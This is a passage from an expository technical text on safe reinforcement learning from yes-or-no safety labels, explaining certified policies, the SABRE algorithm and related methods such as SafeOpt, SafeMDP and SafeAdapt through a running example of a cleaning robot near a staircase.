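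Suppose the owner has labelled "forward" safe in cell 2 and unsafe in cell 9. She knows her own stairs, so she doesn't need a picture of cell 9. The first label excludes $k$ = 0, 1 and 2, and the second excludes 10 and 11, so $k$ can be anything from 3 to 9. In cells 3 to 8, "forward" is safe under some of the seven remaining rules and unsafe under others. A certified policy may therefore go forward only from cells 0, 1 and 2. It can enter cell 3 but can't go on to the pile of dirt in cell 7.

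| Labels for "forward" so far | Possible $k$ | Cells in dispute | Farthest certified cell | Best certified return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 to 11 | 0 to 10 | 0 | 0 |
| safe in 2, unsafe in 9 | 3 to 9 | 3 to 8 | 3 | 3 |
| also safe in 4 | 5 to 9 | 5 to 8 | 5 | 5 |
| also safe in 6 | 7 to 9 | 7 and 8 | 7 | 11 |
| also unsafe in 7 | 7 | none | 7 | 11 |

Each new label either shrinks the version space or leaves it unchanged, so the set of certified policies can grow but never shrink. With threshold rules, the farthest "safe" label determines how far the robot may go. The robot collects the pile without learning where the danger begins, and the last query in the table does not increase its return. In a different class of rules, an "unsafe" label can be the valuable one. If the owner knew that "forward" was unsafe in exactly one cell, finding that cell would show that "forward" was safe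 in all the others.

A designer can make any policy pass the test by adding a layer of software between the agent and the environment, as Bennett and colleagues describe. The layer checks each action and substitutes the fallback policy's action unless the labels show that the chosen one is safe. If the fallback is to stand still, the agent experiences a corridor in which going forward from cell 3 has no effect. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train in this altered corridor, and any policy it produces there is certified when combined with the layer.

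The layer has to work out whether a state is in dispute, and it can't check the rules one by one if there are infinitely many. The experiment by Bennett and colleagues uses rules that add up weighted features of a state-action pair and count the pair as safe if the sum is positive. Each weight is between −1 and 1. The layer then only needs to find the largest and smallest sums the pair could have under weights that fit the labels. If the largest is positive and the smallest is negative, the pair is in dispute. Both searches are linear programs, which computers solve quickly. If the rules were neural networks, the searches would not be linear programs.

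### What the missing labels cost

A robot that keeps to certified policies may earn less than it safely could. Bennett and colleagues put a limit on the loss. They define $U(D)$ as the greatest probability, over all the policies that are truly safe, of meeting at least one state in an episode where some action is in dispute. Let $V(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy, $H$ the horizon, and let the reward at each step be between 0 and 1. Their Lemma 1 concerns any certified policy $\hat\pi$:

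$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi_{\text{safe}}(f^*)}V(\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\Big[\max_{\pi\in\Pi(D)}V(\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\Big]+H\,U(D).$$

The left side is how far $\hat\pi$ falls short of the best truly safe policy, and the bracket is how far it falls short of the best certified one. The bracket is zero once the robot has found the best certified policy, so restricting the robot to certified policies loses at most the horizon times $U(D)$.

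To prove this, take the best truly safe policy and make a copy that takes the same actions in states where no action is disputed and follows the fallback policy in all other states. The copy is certified, because in an undisputed state all the rules in the version space agree with the true rule, so an action that is truly safe is safe under all of them. In an episode with no disputed state, the two policies take the same actions and earn the same reward. In any other episode, the copy earns at most $H$ less, since no step's reward exceeds 1. The copy is truly safe, so it meets a disputed state with probability at most $U(D)$. On average, it therefore earns at most $H\,U(D)$ less than the original, and the best certified policy does at least as well as the copy.

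Suppose all the disputed cells are in a corridor behind a door that is open in one episode out of twenty. With a horizon of 10, no policy can earn more than 10, and the lemma limits the loss to 10 × 0.05 = 0.5.

The limit can be very loose. In our usual corridor, a safe policy can always drive to cell 3, so with labels only in cells 2 and 9, $U(D)$ is 1. Dividing the rewards by 5 brings them within the lemma's range and gives a limit of 10, or 50 in the original units. The real loss is 8. Once the owner labels cell 6 safe, the real loss is zero, but $U(D)$ is still 1 because the best policy stops in cell 7, where "forward" is in dispute. The definition of $U(D)$ also covers every safe policy, including pointless ones that seek out disputed states. The proof uses the probability only for the cautious copy of the best policy, but nobody knows in advance which policy that is.

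The lemma does not address harm. Under this test, missing labels reduce the robot's reward but not its safety. With no labels, the robot stands in cell 0, where it earns no reward and endangers nobody. To earn more, it needs labels in the places that matter. SABRE, the algorithm Bennett and colleagues build on the lemma, sends the robot to look for disputed states within the certified region.

### Three premises, and what happens without them

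Certified policies are safe if the true rule belongs to the class and all the labels are correct. The true rule then fits every label, so it is in the version space, however few labels there are and however the robot chose them. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) makes the same observation about CAL, which removes only rules that disagree with the true one. A certified policy is safe under every rule in the version space, so it is safe under the true rule. The robot also needs a safe fallback policy, so that it always has something it may do. If all these assumptions hold, the robot is certain never to take an unsafe action, during training or afterwards.

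#### The true rule is in the class

As before, a cable on the floor can mislead a robot that considers only threshold rules. If a cable lies across cell 5, "forward" is unsafe in cell 4. But if the owner correctly labels "forward" safe in cell 6, every threshold rule that fits the labels also classifies it as safe in cell 4, so the test certifies driving over the cable. More CAL queries won't help, because these rules all agree about cell 4 and the robot will never ask about it.

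If someone labels cell 4 anyway, no threshold rule fits the labels any more, so the version space is empty. This is a useful warning, but the software has to check for it. The definition of $\Pi(D)$, read literally, now certifies every policy, because no rule remains under which anything is unsafe.

The designer could choose a wider class, such as threshold rules with one extra unsafe cell that can be anywhere. The class then contains the true rule, but the labels in cells 2, 6 and 9 determine the safety of far fewer cells. The extra hazard could be in any unlabelled cell, including cell 0, so the robot needs a label there before it can set off, and then a label for nearly every cell on its way. Bennett and colleagues say that depending on a correct class and a known fallback is a major limitation, and they leave the case where the class is wrong to future work.

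#### The labels are correct

If the cable is removed and the owner mistakenly labels "forward" safe in cell 7, that label and the "unsafe" label in cell 9 leave only $k$ = 8 and $k$ = 9. Both allow the step from cell 7 on to the stairs, so the robot is certified to take a step that makes it fall. *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings* (2019) describes the loss of the true rule as irreversible, because one wrong label removes it and CAL cannot restore it.

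A wrong "unsafe" label also removes the true rule, but under threshold rules the result is milder. If the owner wrongly labels "forward" unsafe in cell 5, every remaining rule is more cautious than the true one, so the robot only stops short. If each rule in the class instead has exactly one unsafe cell, a false alarm about cell 5 certifies the other ten cells as safe, including the real hazard. False alarms are a realistic worry. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), in which a language model works out safety rules from yes-or-no warnings, treats the quality of the warnings as a practical bottleneck and tests the method with a monitor that adds false ones at random.

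The standard fix is an algorithm by Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford called A², for "agnostic active", which never discards a rule because of a single label. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) explains that A² estimates a range for each rule's error rate and discards a rule only if its whole range lies above another rule's. Suppose one rule has an estimated error of 20%, another has 8%, and both estimates are accurate to within 5 percentage points. The first rule's error is then at least 15% and the second's is at most 13%, so A² discards the first. If the estimates are accurate only to within 10 points, the ranges overlap and A² keeps both rules.

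More rules survive this way, so fewer policies are certified, and label noise costs the robot queries and reward. Even so, the guarantee is weaker than before. It holds with high confidence instead of certainty, and it protects the rule with the lowest error rate, which isn't necessarily a safe one. In the corridor with the cable, the most accurate threshold rule is $k$ = 7. It is wrong about a single cell, and that is cell 4, just before the cable. (A later section deals with statistical guarantees for classifiers that can err.)

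#### The fallback is safe

Bennett and colleagues suggest three fallbacks: standing still, ending the episode early, or having an expert take control. Standing still is unsafe if the floor slopes towards the stairs from cell 3 on and the robot's wheels don't lock. A certified policy could take the robot to cell 3, where "forward" is in dispute. The robot would then fall back on standing still, and roll down the corridor and over the edge. Stopping is also unsafe for a car in the fast lane of a motorway, and an expert can take control only while paying attention.

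### Readings instead of verdicts

A binary label doesn't indicate how close a state is to danger. Bennett and colleagues illustrate this with a line of states that has a cluster of "safe" labels at one end and a cluster of "unsafe" labels at the other. Every state between the clusters is in dispute. If the labels are instead noisy numbers, positive for safe and negative for unsafe, and the designer knows that their average varies linearly with position, the robot can fit that relationship and estimate where the average crosses zero. Only a narrow strip around the crossing is then still in dispute.

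The same thing happens in the corridor if the robot has a sensor that measures the distance to the nearest drop. The true distance in cell $c$ is $8-c$, and the designer requires it to be at least 0.5. It can change by at most 1 from one cell to the next. In cell 2 the sensor reads 6, with an error of at most 0.5, so the true distance is at least 5.5 in cell 2 and at least 0.5 in cell 7, five cells farther on. This one reading certifies every cell up to the pile of dirt, whereas one binary label in cell 2 certified only the step into cell 3.

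A function whose value changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance is called $L$-Lipschitz, and a family of algorithms uses this property to extend safety to places the agent hasn't tried. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced the first of them, SafeOpt. One of their applications is choosing patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where some patterns would be painful. SafeOpt starts from a few choices that are known to be safe. It fits a Gaussian process to the results so far, which is a statistical model that gives every possible choice a predicted value $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. From these it calculates a lower bound $\ell_t(x)$ for each choice $x$, and certifies a new choice $x'$ if some certified choice $x$ satisfies

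$$\ell_t(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two and $h$ is the safety threshold. It then tries a certified choice that might be the best one or might help to certify others, picking whichever has the most uncertain value.

The proof of safety is by induction. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a version for an agent that moves between states. The starting states are assumed safe. If every state certified so far is safe and all the lower bounds are valid, the value of a newly certified state is at least a certified neighbour's lower bound minus the largest possible change between the two states. That difference is at least $h$, so the new state is safe too. The lower bounds are statistical and can fail, so the guarantee holds with probability $1-\delta$, where the designer chooses $\delta$. The guarantee for binary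 labels and a correct class had no such allowance for failure.

SafeOpt never reaches safe choices on the far side of an unsafe stretch, and Sui and colleagues judge it only against the best choice it could have reached.

#### Getting there and back

Each trial in SafeOpt is independent of the last, but a robot has to travel between states and might not be able to return. SafeMDP, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016), therefore adds two requirements to certified safety. The robot may enter a safe state only if it can get there from states already cleared for visiting and has a certified way back. SafeMDP needs no separate fallback policy, but it still needs a starting set that is known to be safe, and the robot must know exactly where each action leads. On the sloping floor above, SafeMDP would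 not let the robot enter a cell that it could leave by rolling downhill but never by climbing back.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a model of a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre squares. A simulated rover had to explore without attempting to climb slopes steeper than 25 degrees, a threshold set below the real rover's limit of 30. One corner of the area contains a crater that the rover can enter but not leave. With 525 measurements, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the area that was safely reachable and kept out of the crater. A version that didn't require a safe way back soon got stuck, and one without the slope limit crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move. A version that measured wherever uncertainty was highest, whether or not the measurement could certify anything new as safe, stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

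This run lies outside the theorem, however. The theorem requires intervals of $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations on either side of the prediction, with

$$\beta_t = 2B+300\,\gamma_t\log^3(t/\delta).$$

Here $B$ limits how irregular the safety function can be, and $\gamma_t$ measures how much $t$ readings could reveal about it. With 100 readings and $\delta = 0.01$, the intervals would extend more than 480 standard deviations each way even if $\gamma_t$ were only 1, and a rover using intervals that wide would not get far. Turchetta and colleagues fixed $\beta_t$ at 2 and tuned other settings by hand, so the experiment is evidence that a less cautious version can work on this terrain.

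#### How smooth is smooth enough?

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) report in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that every earlier implementation of SafeOpt-type algorithms they know of sets the width of the intervals by a rule of thumb, which voids the guarantee. Newer formulas give valid intervals that are only slightly wider, but they still require a limit, like $B$, on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This norm roughly measures how sharply the function varies. Fiedler and colleagues see no way at present to derive such a limit from what engineers usually know, and in their simulations a wrong value led to significant safety violations.

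*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler and Menn, 2024) proposes an alternative, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation), which certifies new choices the way the distance sensor did in the corridor. To certify them, it relies only on known limits to how fast the function changes and to the measurement error. It uses the Gaussian process only to choose what to try next, so a bad model can waste trials but can't make them unsafe. In simulations, LoSBO was safe and outperformed existing methods on several types of function. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that the Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as the norm. It instead presents a way to overestimate the norm from data, with a proof of safety. Which is better probably depends on the machine. An engineer may well know how fast a motor can heat up, but is less likely to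 know the norm of its temperature curve.

In either case, the reading has to get worse before the danger arrives. Suppose the robot has a tilt sensor instead of a distance sensor, and it reads zero in every cell from 0 to 7, then jumps when the robot tips over the edge. If the designer concludes from the flat readings that tilt changes slowly, the robot will certify the stairs as safe. Turchetta and colleagues state that safe exploration is impossible without prior knowledge when the safety function can jump.

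People are poor substitutes for a distance sensor because they find verdicts easier to give than numbers, as Chirra and colleagues also assume. A designer with a suitable sensor should probably use it, but there may be no sensor reading for hazards that only the owner can recognise, such as a cherished possession on the floor.

### Staying close to what is known to be safe

Threshold rules and smoothness assumptions both treat some unchecked states as safe. Two methods from 2026 do this less and restrict the policy more directly.

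In Safe-Support Q-Learning, Lim and colleagues start from a behaviour policy $\pi_b$ that is supposed to stay among safe states. It can be a hand-written controller with some randomness added, or an imitation of recordings that contain no unsafe states. The agent learns its table of values $Q$ only from this behaviour, and the new policy is

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\tilde\pi_b(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{a'}\tilde\pi_b(a'\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a')/\lambda}},\qquad \tilde\pi_b(a\mid s)=(1-\eta)\,\pi_b(a\mid s)+\frac{\eta}{|\mathcal{A}|}.$$

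The new policy favours actions that are both common in the safe behaviour and valuable for the task. A larger $\lambda$ keeps it closer to the safe behaviour. The small number $\eta$ gives each of the $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions some probability, which the mathematics requires.

Because of $\eta$, the restriction is soft. Suppose $\pi_b$ never goes forward in cell 7, and $\eta$ is 0.03. With three actions, $\tilde\pi_b$ gives "forward" a probability of 1%. If all three actions have the same $Q$ value, the new policy also goes forward 1% of the time. If an error inflates the value of "forward" by $5\lambda$, it goes forward 60% of the time. Such errors are plausible, since the agent has never seen what happens after it goes forward there, and Lim and colleagues designed the method partly to suppress them. They acknowledge that the method leaves a small chance of visiting unsafe states in practice,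 and that a behaviour policy imitated from recordings doesn't strictly guarantee safety.

In tests on CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole balanced, the method achieved the maximum return when the pushes were discrete, while most of the comparison methods were unstable or failed to learn. Among the agents that achieved the maximum return, it let the pole tilt least. With continuous pushes and a behaviour policy learned by imitating recordings, it became too cautious and performed poorly. Some of the other methods did better by extrapolating beyond the data, which this method is meant to avoid.

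*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) restricts the numerical parameters of the policy's neural network. The method is for a robot that already behaves safely in one task and then trains for another, which can make it forget how to avoid danger. It first lists every state in which at least one action is unsafe, along with that state's safe actions. In the corridor, these states are cells 7 to 10. SafeAdapt then looks for the largest range around each parameter such that any network within all the ranges still picks a safe action in every listed state. After each step of training for the new task, it moves any parameter outside its range back to the edge.

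To check a whole range of networks at once, SafeAdapt calculates the lowest total probability that any of them could give to the safe actions in a state. If there are $M$ safe actions, this total must be above $M/(1+M)$. In cell 7, "stay" and "back" are safe, so their total must exceed two thirds. At least one of them then has a probability above one third, and "forward" has less than one third, so a robot that always takes its most probable action will not go forward. A robot that chose actions at random according to their probabilities could still go forward.

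Anisimov and colleagues tested this on Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, training agents on one layout and then on another. After ordinary retraining, agents took a safe action in 88% of the listed states of the first layout, and only 10% of their episodes there were safe. A common method that discourages changes to important parameters raised these figures to 94% and 60%. With SafeAdapt both were 100%. All three methods solved the new layout every time. On larger grids, up to eight by eight, SafeAdapt still scored 100% on the old layout but did slightly worse than the others on the new one.

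The proof doesn't need to assume that safety follows a threshold or varies smoothly, but it does need a complete list, so that nothing has to be inferred. Anisimov and colleagues generate the list with a program that has the hole locations, which is possible on a small grid but not for a robot that relies on camera images. The certificate also covers only the first task. The second layout has holes in different places, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid them. If the robot moved to a new house, its certificate would still apply to the old staircase but not to the new one.

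## Exploring safely to find out which labels are missing

With labels only in cells 2 and 9, the robot may not go past cell 3. It needs more labels to reach the pile of dirt, and it has to collect them without taking any action whose safety the existing labels leave uncertain.

The obvious method is to just let the robot clean. It pursues reward with certified policies, and when it meets a state where an action is in dispute, it switches to the fallback policy and asks the owner about that state. This works well in our corridor because the robot moves forward to reach the dirt. It enters cell 3 to vacuum it, learns that "forward" is safe there, enters cell 4, and continues in the same way to cell 7.

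Now suppose cells 3 to 6 are already clean, and each move reduces the reward by 0.1 because it drains the battery. Entering cell 3 brings only this penalty, since the robot is not yet allowed to go further. A robot that learns from reward will therefore settle in cell 2. It may wander into cell 3 while it is still experimenting, but nothing makes it go there, so it could take a very long time to discover that it can safely reach the pile.

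Bennett and colleagues call this method naive and object that it is hard to guarantee how fast the disputes will disappear. It also gives the designer no control over the number of queries. CAL, which asks only where the remaining rules disagree, has known limits on its number of queries, but they apply when every example comes from the same source. A robot changes the states it sees whenever it changes its policy. After asking all it needs to about the kitchen, it may discover that the hall is dirtier and have to start asking again there.

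### Rewarding the robot for finding disputes

SABRE (safe binary-feedback reinforcement learning), the algorithm that Bennett and colleagues propose instead, looks for missing labels first and pursues the real reward afterwards. It works in rounds:

1. Work out the certified policies from the labels so far, and keep this set fixed for the whole round.
2. Replace the task reward with an artificial one, which is 1 in any state where some action is in dispute and 0 elsewhere. Train the robot on this reward with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, using certified policies only.
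3. Run the resulting policy for $m$ episodes and record every state it visits.
4. Between episodes, ask the labeller about each action that is still in dispute in a recorded state, and add the answers to $D$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the round has had $B$ passes, updating the artificial reward each time.
6. Start the next round with the larger set of certified policies. After $N$ rounds, train the robot on the real reward, again with certified policies only.

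The robot never has to wait for an answer in the middle of an episode. If it reaches a disputed state, it takes an action that it knows to be safe and asks later. It may ask only about states it has observed. (The next section covers ways to ask about states the robot has not visited.)

The corridor run starts from the labels in cells 2 and 9, which leave $k$ between 3 and 9. In the first round, the robot can earn the artificial reward only by going to cell 3, so it goes there and asks about "forward".

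| Round | Farthest certified cell | Query | Answer | Possible $k$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | "forward" in 3 | safe | 4 to 9 |
| 2 | 4 | "forward" in 4 | safe | 5 to 9 |
| 3 | 5 | "forward" in 5 | safe | 6 to 9 |
| 4 | 6 | "forward" in 6 | safe | 7 to 9 |
| 5 | 7 | "forward" in 7 | unsafe | 7 |

The robot settles every dispute with five queries, while a learner that could ask about any cell would need at most three. The robot also reaches the pile when cells 3 to 6 are clean, because the artificial reward makes it move forward whether or not there is dirt.

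The robot gains only one cell per round, however many passes the round has. In round 1 no certified policy goes beyond cell 3, and the answer about cell 3 doesn't enlarge the set of policies until round 2. The proof sets the number of rounds equal to the horizon $H$ because an episode has $H$ steps and, in the worst case, each round opens up only one more of them.

The argument is by induction on the number of rounds. Every policy starts from the same distribution of states, so one round makes disputes rare at the first step. For step $n$, we compare any truly safe policy with a certified copy that acts identically until it meets a dispute. The earlier rounds make it unlikely that the two policies diverge before step $n$, and round $n$ makes it unlikely that the copy meets a dispute by then. The original policy is therefore unlikely to meet one either. After $H$ rounds this holds for the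 whole episode, so $U(D)$ is small, and by Lemma 1 the robot loses little reward by keeping to certified policies.

Bennett and colleagues keep the policies fixed during a round because it makes the proof work. They suspect that a better analysis could justify updating the policies after every pass, which would make the algorithm simpler.

### How fast the disputes disappear

The number of labels SABRE needs depends heavily on how much one batch of answers settles. Learning theorists measure this with the disagreement coefficient. Define the distance between two safety rules as the probability that they disagree about a state the robot meets, and let $B(r)$ be the set of rules within distance $r$ of the true one. The coefficient is

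$$\theta=\sup_{r>0}\frac{\Pr(\text{some two rules in } B(r) \text{ disagree about the state})}{r}.$$

*Activized Learning* (2011) informally describes the disagreement coefficient as the rate at which the region of disagreement collapses, and uses thresholds as an example. Suppose a corridor has one boundary between safe and unsafe, and the robot is equally likely to be anywhere in it. Rules that are wrong about at most 5% of the corridor place the boundary within 5% of the true one on either side, so the region where they disagree covers 10%. If they are wrong about at most 1%, it covers 2%. The ratio of the region's size to the maximum error is 2 as long as the boundary isn't too close to an end, so the region shrinks in proportion to the maximum error of the remaining rules.

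The coefficient is much larger if the hazard could be anywhere. Suppose the class allows a single unsafe stretch, such as a cable, of any length, and the corridor has none. A rule that marks a 1% stretch of the corridor unsafe is wrong about only that 1%. But the stretch could be anywhere, so the places where these rules differ cover the whole corridor, and the ratio is 100. For stretches of 0.1% it is 1,000, and it grows without limit as they get shorter. The robot therefore has to look at nearly the whole corridor to rule out a short cable.

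SABRE's theorem assumes that the coefficient is at most some finite number $d_\theta$ for every safe policy at every step. Hanneke's *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) has a chapter on finding such bounds, and Bennett and colleagues cite the book for the result that linear rules have one if the examples are spread out enough. Decision trees are easy for people to read, but *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) proves that without additional assumptions their coefficient has no useful bound, and the number of labels then grows polynomially.

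When the coefficient is finite, a batch of labels of fixed size removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining disagreement. Suppose a policy meets a disputed state at some step with probability $p$, and the labeller answers queries about a sample of these states. With enough answers, every rule farther than $p/(4\theta)$ from the truth will probably be wrong about at least one of them, and SABRE will discard it. By the definition of $\theta$, the policy's probability of meeting a state that the remaining rules dispute is then at most $p/4$. The required batch size grows with $\theta^2$ and the VC dimension but doesn't depend on $p$, so five batches of the same size reduce the probability from 1 to below 0.001.

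This is also how CAL saves labels in ordinary classification. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* describes a version that at least halves the probability that the remaining rules disagree in each round, so the number of labels grows with $\log(1/\epsilon)$. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) calculates that when the true rule is in the class, a passive learner needs about $d/\epsilon$ labels, where $d$ is the VC dimension. Most of those labels are wasted on cases where the remaining rules already agree.

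The robot needs fewer labels but not fewer episodes. If a disputed state turns up in one episode in a thousand, the robot has to run about a thousand episodes to find each new state to ask the owner about.

But many policies have to become nearly free of disputes, and running one of them may resolve few of the others' disputes. The policy-cover dimension $d_\Pi$ limits this problem. It is the smallest number $d$ such that, for any set of safe policies, some $d$ policies together visit every group of states at least as often as any single policy in the set does. In an environment with $S$ states, $d_\Pi$ is at most $S$, because for each state we can pick the policy that visits it most.

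Let $\mu$ be the highest rate at which any certified policy meets disputes. The $d_\Pi$ covering policies then have a combined rate of at most $d_\Pi\,\mu$. Each pass runs a policy whose rate is close to the current maximum and at least halves that policy's rate. While the maximum stays above $\mu/2$, this lowers the combined rate by at least $\mu/8$. The combined rate cannot fall below zero, so the maximum rate halves within $8d_\Pi$ passes.

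### What the theorem guarantees

Bennett and colleagues' Theorem 2 puts these pieces together. With probability at least $1-\delta$, SABRE returns a policy whose expected return is within $\epsilon$ of the best truly safe policy. It needs at most

$$n_{\text{episodes}}=\tilde O\Big(\frac{H^4 d_\Pi\, d_\theta^2\, d_{VC}\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}+H\,d_\Pi\, n_{\text{Alg}}(\epsilon/H^2,\delta)\Big)$$

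episodes and, again with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$n_{\text{labels}}=\tilde O\big(A\,H^2 d_\Pi\, d_\theta^2\, d_{VC}\log(1/\epsilon)\log(1/\delta)\big)$$

labels. Here $A$ is the number of actions, $d_{VC}$ is the VC dimension of the class of safety rules, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and further logarithms. The quantity $n_{\text{Alg}}(\epsilon,\delta)$ is the number of episodes that the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm needs to come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy in a given set, with probability $1-\delta$. The algorithm has to manage this for any reward, including the artificial one, without ever running a policy outside the set.

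Reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies $1/\epsilon$ by 100 but $\log(1/\epsilon)$ by only 3. The number of episodes grows at least as fast as $1/\epsilon$, and usually faster, depending on the underlying algorithm. For environments with a modest number of distinct states, Bennett and colleagues suggest UCB-VI, with which the number of episodes grows with $1/\epsilon^2$. The theorem therefore suits a robot that can easily practise for many episodes but whose owner has little time to label states.

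For a small problem, the limits are far too high to be useful. The corridor has three actions, a horizon of 10, a $d_\Pi$ of at most 11, a $d_\theta$ of at most 2 and a VC dimension of 1. Multiplying these as in the formula gives 13,200 labels before any constants or logarithms, but the corridor has only 33 state-action pairs and the robot needed five queries. With UCB-VI and $\epsilon = 0.1$, a similar calculation gives trillions of episodes. The formulas are more useful for showing how the numbers of labels and episodes grow, especially when the observations are camera images and there is no finite list of pairs to label.

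*Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* describes another measure that sometimes gives a tighter limit for CAL, the smallest number of labels that would produce the same version space. After the run above, this number is 2, because "safe" in cell 6 and "unsafe" in cell 7 imply all the other answers.

Safety doesn't depend on any of these calculations. SABRE runs only certified policies, so under the earlier premises its safety is certain, not just highly probable. If the underlying algorithm trains badly or the disagreement coefficient is infinite, the robot may ask too many questions or collect too little reward, but it stays safe. A designer can therefore use a learning algorithm that has no guarantees, as Bennett and colleagues do in their experiment.

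### The experiment

Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE in a block MDP, an environment in which a limited number of hidden states produce endlessly varied observations. Theirs had 21 hidden states, four actions and a horizon of 5. The hidden states formed four paths:

- A high-reward path, which paid 0.2 for each of four steps and 2 for the last one, for a maximum return of 2.8.
- A low-reward path, which cost 1 per step.
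- A safe path, where the fallback action led and which paid nothing for the rest of the episode.
- An unsafe path, which the agent entered by taking an unsafe action.

Each action also came with a list of numerical safety features, and the true safety rule was a weighted sum of them. Only a few features varied at each step on the high-reward path, so an agent learned the weights slowly from labels there. All the features varied on the low-reward path, so an agent had to give up reward at first to learn the safety rule quickly.

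SABRE used PPO (proximal policy optimisation) as its underlying algorithm, which is popular and works well in practice but has no proof of efficiency. Each run had 7,000 episodes. SABRE spent the first 5,500 looking for disputes in five rounds, the next 1,000 learning the task, and the last 500 running the finished policy. Over five runs with different random seeds, it took no unsafe actions and ended with a return close to the best possible. The labeller labelled roughly 0.2% of the state-action pairs the agent encountered, or about 70 labels for 35,000 steps if we count one pair per step. Ordinary PPO, trained on reward alone, reached a similar return more directly but took many unsafe actions while learning.

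In an appendix, Bennett and colleagues compare SABRE with a naive method that pursues the task reward from the start, takes only actions it knows to be safe, and can ask for labels as often as SABRE does. SABRE learned the safety rule accurately in fewer rounds of labelling, and in one setting it reached a return of 1.9 with about 70 queries, the fewest of any run. Overall, though, they call the naive method almost as competitive. They designed the environment to reward deliberate exploration, so SABRE's advantage may be smaller still where reward and safety information lie in the same direction, as they do in our corridor with its dirt. They leave open whether the naive method has guarantees or cases where it fails badly.

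### How much the experiment tests

SABRE took no unsafe actions, but this is weak evidence that it would be safe in practice. The true rule was a weighted sum of the features, the class contained all such rules (up to a scale that makes no difference), and a program gave correct labels. The proof already rules out unsafe actions under these conditions, so an unsafe action would have shown a bug in the code or a mistake in the proof.

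The number of labels is more informative, because the theorem's limit is so loose. With 21 hidden states and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the settings in the proof would require more than a thousand passes per round, whereas Bennett and colleagues used one. But with four actions and five steps there are only 1,024 possible action sequences, so PPO could find the disputed states without much searching. In a real house, an exploration algorithm could fail to find a disputed doorway, and the robot would then never ask about the room behind it.

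A designer of a real robot would also have to find suitable features. Bennett and colleagues suggest training a neural network to produce them from the labels collected so far, then either treating them as correct or allowing for a limited error. A more flexible class of rules can make labels useless. Some kernel methods, which compare each new case with the labelled ones, can fit any pattern of labels, so every unlabelled pair stays in dispute unless the designer assumes a minimum gap between safe and unsafe cases.

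Another suggestion is to train several networks on the same labels and treat a pair as disputed if the networks' predictions for it differ. Bennett and colleagues warn that the guarantee may then fail. If all the networks wrongly predict that an action is safe, the robot won't ask about it, just as the robot that considered only threshold rules never asked about the cable.

Simple rules may be good enough in standard simulators. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) presents a method that learns from 200 recorded trajectories, each labelled only for whether its total cost exceeded a budget, and then filters other recordings to select which to imitate. The 200 trajectories contain about 200,000 states. Using only about 2,000 states raised the share of unsafe trajectories among those selected only slightly, from 29% to 35%. Replacing the yes-or-no labels with the actual costs did not help. The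 paper attributes these results to a few simple features that separate safe from unsafe behaviour in these environments. If so, success in them is poor evidence that a method would work in a house where the hazards include cords, pets and someone's favourite possessions.

### Relaxing the requirements

SABRE needs perfect labels on single actions, a labeller who can judge any observed state, and a known safe action to fall back on in every state. Later methods relax some of these requirements, often by giving up certainty. LoBiSaRL, by Wachi and colleagues, drops the need for a known safe action but guarantees safety only with high probability. RLSF, by Chirra and colleagues, uses one label for a whole stretch of a trajectory. *TraCeS* (2025) starts from labels on whole trajectories and infers which steps broke the constraint. A label given after the agent has acted may come too late to prevent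 an unsafe action, so RLSF and *TraCeS* give up SABRE's protection during training.

Noisy labels are a harder problem. For ordinary classification, *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) presents an efficient active learner that still needs exponentially fewer labels, without assuming low noise. The learner estimates how likely each label is instead of searching for the classifier with the fewest errors, which is computationally intractable even for linear rules. Using it in SABRE would require extending the analysis to examples that change with the policy, and safety would then hold only with high probability.

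Exploring within a growing set of safe policies also works when the environment itself is unknown. *ActSafe* (2024) sends the agent where its model of the environment is least certain, but only with policies that the model already shows to be safe. Like SABRE, it replaces the task reward with a measure of the agent's uncertainty. This uncertainty is about the effects of actions, so the agent can reduce it by acting and observing the result, without asking a labeller.

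Some of the difficulty of learning safely may be unavoidable. SABRE's theorem gives only upper limits on episodes and labels, so a better algorithm might need far fewer. In *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, Sridharan and Yoo (2024) study a learner that must satisfy an unknown constraint in every round with high probability. They define a measure of how difficult a problem is to learn safely, show that their algorithm's losses depend on it, and prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence in the long run.

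#### Doing without the labeller

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies the case where no labeller is available but the agent still has a safe fallback. The agent receives a series of inputs, and for each one it either follows a policy it learned earlier or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0, while following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Similar inputs give similar results.

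An agent that abstains also doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted. SABRE's robot can stop in cell 3 and still find out whether "forward" is safe, because the owner tells it. Without an owner, the robot has to infer this from places where it has already gone forward.

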